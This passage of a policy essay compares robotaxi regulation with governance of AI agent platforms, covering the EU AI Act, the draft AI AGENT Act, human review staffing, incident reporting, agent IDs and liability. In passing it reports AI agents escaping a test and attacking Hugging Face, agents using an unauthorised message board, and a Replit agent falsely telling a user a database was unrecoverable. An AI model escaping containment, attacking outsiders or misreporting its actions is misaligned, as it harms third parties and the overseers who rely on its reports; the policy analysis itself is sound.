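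The AI Act may not apply to these incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a system or model on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the Irish law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly does not cover such activities. An unnamed Commission official answered that the Commission would not police testing itself, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official pointed out that Hugging Face has customers in the EU.

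Scannell's view fits the wording of the exemption better, because the exemption depends on when the activity took place, not where the damage occurred. The exemption excludes "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase describes a planned trial outside the laboratory and is hard to apply to an agent that was never supposed to leave it.

The Commission has a better argument in another part of the Act. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks that may come from a model's development, sale or use. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The companies could reply that this duty begins only when a model is on the market. If so, whether the duty applied may depend on which models were involved and whether the companies had released them by the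 time of the incidents.

The purpose of the exemption supports the Commission's position more than its wording does. Lawmakers can reasonably exempt laboratory tests if failures don't affect anyone outside. But OpenAI's test affected Hugging Face, which had no say in it, just as Elaine Herzberg had no say in Uber's. California requires companies to get a permit before they test self-driving cars on public roads.

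The organisations that the agents hacked might also seek damages. In California, AB 316 would stop either company from arguing in its defence that its agent acted autonomously. A claim under the federal hacking law would be harder, because that law punishes intentional access and neither company appears to have intended any. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning treats the agent as only a tool, and in these cases no user sent it to the site. Negligence would be the more natural claim, and it would depend on whether the company took reasonable care to contain an agent that it knew could hack.

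## Which robotaxi rules would carry over to agent platforms

Lawsuits over AI agents begin after somebody has lost data or money, but robotaxi regulators can also act before any harm occurs. California decides where a company's cars may run, requires the company to answer the phone, and can reduce the size of its fleet if the cars keep making the same mistake. No government appears to license agent platforms this way yet, but bills, draft rules and research papers include many elements of such a system.

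### A permit for a stated use

A robotaxi permit covers certain roads, speeds and weather, while an agent's permit would cover tasks and permissions. The hotel chain's booking agent might be allowed to read guests' emails, change reservations and refund up to $200, but not to open payroll files. The platform could enforce most of these limits by not giving the agent a password, though that may not stop the most capable agents, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

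The nearest proposal is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026. Companies that offer agents to consumers would have to register with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before their agents could shop, book travel or manage accounts on large online platforms, meaning those with more than 50 million users a month, according to CyberScoop. Under the June draft, the FTC could set a different scope of access for each commercial setting and remove companies that repeatedly break their duties to users, according to the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The bill went to the Senate commerce committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

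This is closer to a permit to enter other companies' websites than a permit to operate. The hotel's booking agent would probably not need to register, because it works for a business inside that business's own systems. An agent like Replit's probably wouldn't either. KBY Technologies' *UK Regulators' Letter on Personal AI Agents* (2026) reports that the heads of four British regulators wrote to ministers in November that companies must meet their existing legal duties before they launch personal agents.

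A permit is reliable only if the evidence behind it is. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes certificates stating which tools an agent can use, how much it may do without approval and how it handles sensitive data. An inspector could check the list of tools fairly easily. Nobody can yet certify that an agent will never break a safety rule, and a certificate implying otherwise would create false confidence.

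Certifiers can also be careless. Chan and colleagues cite the case of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. One study found that the sites TRUSTe certified were less trustworthy than those it did not. The AI AGENT Act would rely partly on independent certifiers, and courts would presume that a certified company had complied unless someone proved otherwise. A lax certifier could therefore give a bad platform some legal protection.

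Reviewing every agent would overwhelm any regulator. It makes more sense to require a permit only for agents allowed to take the few actions that can do lasting damage to other people, such as moving money or deleting live records.

### A phone line with the power to stop agents

In California, an emergency official must be able to reach someone at a robotaxi company within 30 seconds. If a similar rule applied to agent platforms, the person who took the call would need to find the right agent, pause it and revoke its permissions.

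Existing rules and proposals mostly help people who already have a relationship with the platform. The AI AGENT Act would let users withdraw an agent's authority and have websites act on the withdrawal. The EU AI Act requires businesses to stop using a high-risk system that they believe is dangerous. Neither gives people without that relationship a number to call. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes a price-checking agent that overwhelms another company's server. That company can see the requests but can't tell whose account is behind them.

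The platform would also have to decide in advance who has authority to act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assigning responsibility to specific roles before agents from several organisations start working together, so that nobody has to identify a single culprit during an emergency.

Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause damage. If an agent moving 1,000 customer records has deleted 600 from the old system but copied only 400 to the new one, stopping it then would leave at least 200 records in neither system. A platform therefore needs an equivalent of the robotaxi's minimal risk condition, perhaps by making the agent finish or reverse its current step before it stops. Chan and colleagues call tools for reversing an agent's actions "rollbacks". They warn that rollbacks can't undo physical harm and may make developers and users less careful, and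 they suggest insurance with deductibles to counter that carelessness.

Keeping one person on the line at all times takes 168 hours of work a week, or at least four full-time employees, which is a heavy cost for a three-person start-up. Several small platforms could share a contractor, provided the contractor could stop their agents.

### Why 10,000 agents need 667 people

Approving what agents do takes far more staff than answering emergency calls. Suppose 10,000 agents each ask a person for a two-minute decision twice an hour. By the formula for remote assistants, they keep about 667 people busy:

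**10,000 × 2 × 2 ÷ 60 ≈ 667**

The platform would need about 2,800 reviewers, each working 40 hours a week, to cover every hour of the week. At $20 an hour per reviewer, human review would cost $1.33 an hour for each agent, or $960 in a 30-day month, compared with the $100 a month that the dental practice in the earlier example paid for its agent.

A platform that hired only 50 reviewers would give them nine seconds per decision. It could truthfully advertise that a human approves every important action, but the reviewers would have little time to understand what they were approving. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) calls this risk "human oversight nominalism", or oversight in name only. Chan and colleagues add that people ignore warnings that come too often and tend to trust automated systems without checking them, as the Tempe crash showed.

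The platform could instead ask its customers to approve their own agents' actions. This would take a customer with one agent four minutes an hour, but an office with 15 agents would need one employee to approve actions full time. The platform could also use an automated reviewer that refers only the hardest 5% of decisions to people, which would cut the staff to about 33. The software would then approve 19,000 decisions an hour by itself. If one in 10,000 of those was a harmful mistake, it would approve about two an hour.

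Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that ordinary monitoring may not work on agents that act at superhuman speed and scale. Human review can still help, but a platform should save it for actions that are hard to reverse. A company that promises human oversight should disclose how many decisions its reviewers handle, how long they spend on each and how often they reject one.

### Incident reports with fixed fields

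California regulators ask operators how many minutes a robotaxi was immobilized and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. Specific questions like these make it harder to omit the worst fact. If Cruise's crash form had included a question about whether the car moved again after the collision, the paralegal who filled it in would have had to find out.

A form for agents could have fields for the model's version, the agent's instructions and permissions, whether a person approved the action, and what the agent told the user afterwards. The last field would have captured the Replit agent's false message that the database was beyond recovery. A platform would need good records to complete the form, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends logging each action, each handover between agents and the intermediate results.

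Article 73 of the EU AI Act already requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to national authorities. A platform that sells a hiring agent under its own name would be the provider. An employer using the agent has a separate duty to tell the platform about a serious incident immediately. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The Commission has also published a draft reporting form.

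The other duty, in Article 55, falls on providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Commission has a separate reporting form for these providers and states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", the companies that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) lists the events they must report, including a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A California State Assembly analysis of the bill describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The report is short and covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally,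 according to the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack. Fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review.

| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 | California, SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of a high-risk system | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Frontier developer |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
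| Does it bind an agent platform? | Yes, if it sells a high-risk system under its own name | Only if it also provides the model | Only if it also develops a frontier model |

Article 73 has required platforms to report incidents with high-risk systems since August 2, 2026, but it has little practical effect so far because the Act does not yet regulate those systems. According to Lewis Silkin (2026), amendments that took effect six days before that date postponed the rules on high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the delay covers the sections that classify and regulate them.

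The bigger gap is that none of these duties would cover an ordinary office agent. The dental practices' $200 million loss in the earlier example would fall below SB 53's $1 billion threshold. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that SB 53 also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A model provider could therefore blame the platform's tools and file no report, and the platform has no duty to file one either. The platform could still report voluntarily, because Cal OES, the state's emergency office, invites confidential reports from the public on its web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

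*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) found that uncertainty about liability can discourage companies from documenting and sharing incidents, and that no dedicated, secure reporting system existed. Warner has proposed a voluntary reporting system in a companion bill. Confidential reports would help engineers learn from one another's failures. But a company that has just lost its customers' data is the least likely to come forward, so companies should be required to report serious losses.

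### Limits on scale and permissions

After repeated failures, a regulator could make a platform halve the number of its agents, require approval for every refund, or limit its agents to read-only access to files. These restrictions would be equivalent to California's orders to cut a robotaxi fleet or keep it off freeways.

The draft AI AGENT Act gives much of this power to websites. A large website could cap how many requests an agent makes and charge for any excess. It could also block an agent over a security problem. The agent's maker would then have about 14 days to fix the problem and could appeal to the FTC. The FTC's main sanctions against a single company would be penalties and removal from the register.

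This arrangement creates a conflict of interest, because a website such as Amazon may compete with the agents it restricts. The draft tries to limit this conflict by requiring websites to publish their security standards and report each denial to the FTC. It would be safer to let the FTC impose the intermediate limits itself, as the California DMV does for robotaxis.

Limiting the number of agents also works poorly because an agent, unlike a robotaxi, can copy itself and may create a hundred helpers for one task. A cap on what all the agents can do together works better. For example, if a platform's agents can refund no more than $5,000 a day in total, that limit holds whether one agent or 500 issue the refunds.

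### A number plate for agents

A cyclist can report a robotaxi's number plate without knowing who wrote its software. Chan and colleagues use number plates to explain "identity binding", which confirms the identity of a person or company and links it to an agent or its actions. The name does not have to be public. A website's operator might learn only that an agent belongs to a registered platform, while a court could order the platform to name the customer.

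They also propose an ID for each running copy of an agent, which could carry the agent's certificates and show which other agent created it. Such IDs would have been useful after the Hugging Face attack. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's account of findings by the evaluation group METR, more than 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them carried out the attack.

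*How to Count AIs* (2026) calls the link between an AI's actions and the humans responsible for it "thin" identity. An investigator would need only that link to hold OpenAI accountable for the attack. Engineers trying to stop the attack and repair the damage would also want to know which copies did what.

Estonia is drafting a public register through which a person could obtain an "agent code" that shows when an AI agent is acting for them, and officials could look up whom the agent represents. Economy minister Liina Vahtras, who made the general case for registration in *Before we power businesses with AI agents* (Vahtras, 2026), gives the example of agents that buy flights with their users' credit cards. Estonia first planned to let people and companies register several agents each but has narrowed this to one agent per individual, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia's AI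 agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). The experts fear that the register would create security risks and fail to meet its goals. Because the narrower plan leaves out companies, the register would not cover agent platforms at first.

US intelligence official Doug Cossa has called for digital IDs for AI agents, but federal agencies have no shared system for establishing an agent's identity, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

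*Who Governs the Machine?* proposes that every agent's ID lead to a named human owner with real accountability. That person would need the authority to stop the agent. Otherwise they would become another moral crumple zone, blamed for behavior they had little control over.

Chocron and colleagues have developed a way to trace agents that carry no ID:

1. An authorised investigator, such as a police force or a website's abuse team, puts a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it. This might be an invented reference code in a reply to a customer service agent.
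2. The investigator notes when the agent reads it.
3. The model provider searches its logs for the phrase within that short period.
4. A match reveals the account behind the agent.

The method identified agents almost perfectly in tests where nobody tried to evade it. If an operator filters out odd phrases, the investigator can hide the signal in information the agent needs for its task, such as the combination of a web page's subject and layout. But the method works only when the agent uses a model on a provider's servers, because an operator running an open-weight model on its own computers leaves no log with a provider.

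Chan and colleagues warn that thieves could steal IDs, and that leaked records could show attackers which agents are worth hijacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged identity schemes too new to show whether they would work at scale. Even so, a visible ID for the platform seems worth the risk, because an outsider can't use a contact line or file a useful complaint without knowing whose agent it is.

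### Where the comparison is weakest

Robotaxis use public roads, so the state can require a permit to drive on them. The internet has no equivalent authority. Websites, cloud companies and payment networks each control access to their own services, and an agent shut out of one can often use another.

Agents also have no agreed measure of exposure comparable to miles for cars. Suppose a platform's agents make ten serious mistakes in 100,000 tasks, and each task takes 50 actions. The platform could accurately advertise either one failure per 10,000 tasks or one per 500,000 actions. Tasks also vary far more than miles do, since renaming a file and paying a supplier could each count as one. Regulators could start with narrow measures, such as wrong payments per million dollars moved.

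Jurisdiction is clearer for robotaxis than for AI agents. A robotaxi in San Francisco is in California, but a hotel in Lisbon might use a Texan platform, a Californian model and reviewers in Manila to answer a guest in Tokyo. Several regulators can then claim the same incident, or each can leave it to the others. After the escapes in 2026, Britain's data protection regulator and the European Commission both questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. The British regulator said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", according to *AI agents* (Neely, 2026).

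Model updates are the hardest difference to handle. A Waymo software update changes Waymo's own fleet, but an update to a popular AI model can change hundreds of companies' platforms at once, and those companies may all be unable to inspect or repair the new version. Restricting the platforms one at a time would treat a single fault as hundreds of unrelated ones. A regulator would need the power to order the model provider to restore the old version, much as a recall covers every car with the same defect.

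### Which company should answer first

Agency law helps only partly. Kolt uses it to identify three problems with AI agents: they may know things their principal doesn't, they have discretion that is hard to define, and they may not act in the principal's interest. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) argues against applying the doctrine directly and treats it as a list of harms to avoid. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) would use it to train agents to be more loyal. But a more loyal agent can't pay damages, so the law still has to choose which company is liable.

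*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews this debate and describes one proposal to identify the principal by looking at who is involved, who supervises the agent and who can directly control it. Under this test, the principal would usually be the platform or its business customer. The paper also cautions that the debate relies on common law and neglects other legal systems, which is a serious limitation for companies that operate across borders.

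The proposed AI AGENT Act would not divide losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an agent exceeds its instructions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

The platform should be accountable first because, like a fleet operator, it sets the limits, keeps the records and can stop a run. It can also test a model update on old tasks before adopting it, and withhold dangerous permissions until the update passes. This answers the platform's best objection, that it can't repair the model itself, but it works only if the model's provider lets customers keep the previous version for a while. Small platforms would struggle with the cost of testing and insurance, so lighter duties for agents that only draft emails would help. A small platform whose agents move money should still be insured, because a victim can lose just as much when the company is small.

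One option is to make the model provider pay first when an agent causes harm. Only the provider can fix the model, and it may see the same failure across many platforms. Liability would give it a strong reason to test updates. Providers can object that they seldom know what customers use the model for. They could charge more for risky uses or forbid them, as an insurer might, but this wouldn't work for open-weight models, whose provider may have no contract with the operator, no logs and no way to recall a copy. Making these providers pay for every misuse might lead them to stop releasing models that thousands of small companies rely on. But if they were fully exempt, platforms could choose open models and leave victims with claims against companies that have no money.

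Joint liability would let an injured outsider claim the full amount from either the platform or the model provider, as under the EU's new Product Liability Directive. Whichever company paid could then seek a share from the other. This protects the victim if one company is insolvent, but a contract between the companies can prevent the one that paid from recovering the other's full share. Suppose a platform pays $100,000 for a loss that was 70% the fault of a model update. It should recover $70,000 from the provider, but if their contract caps the provider's liability at $20,000, the platform bears $80,000 despite being only 30% at fault. Providers could fairly answer that caps keep their prices low and that, as the richest defendants, they would attract every claim. A law could allow caps on what providers owe for the platform's own business losses, but not on the provider's share of harm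 to outsiders.

Joint liability looks best when the model runs on the provider's servers, because the provider and the platform both have records and can each prevent some of the harm. With an open-weight model, the platform should normally be liable first, since it chose the model, may have retrained it and is the only company that can switch it off. The model's maker should still be liable for a fault that was present at release and would have been found by reasonable testing. If the platform has retrained the model, it may be very hard to prove that the fault was present at release.
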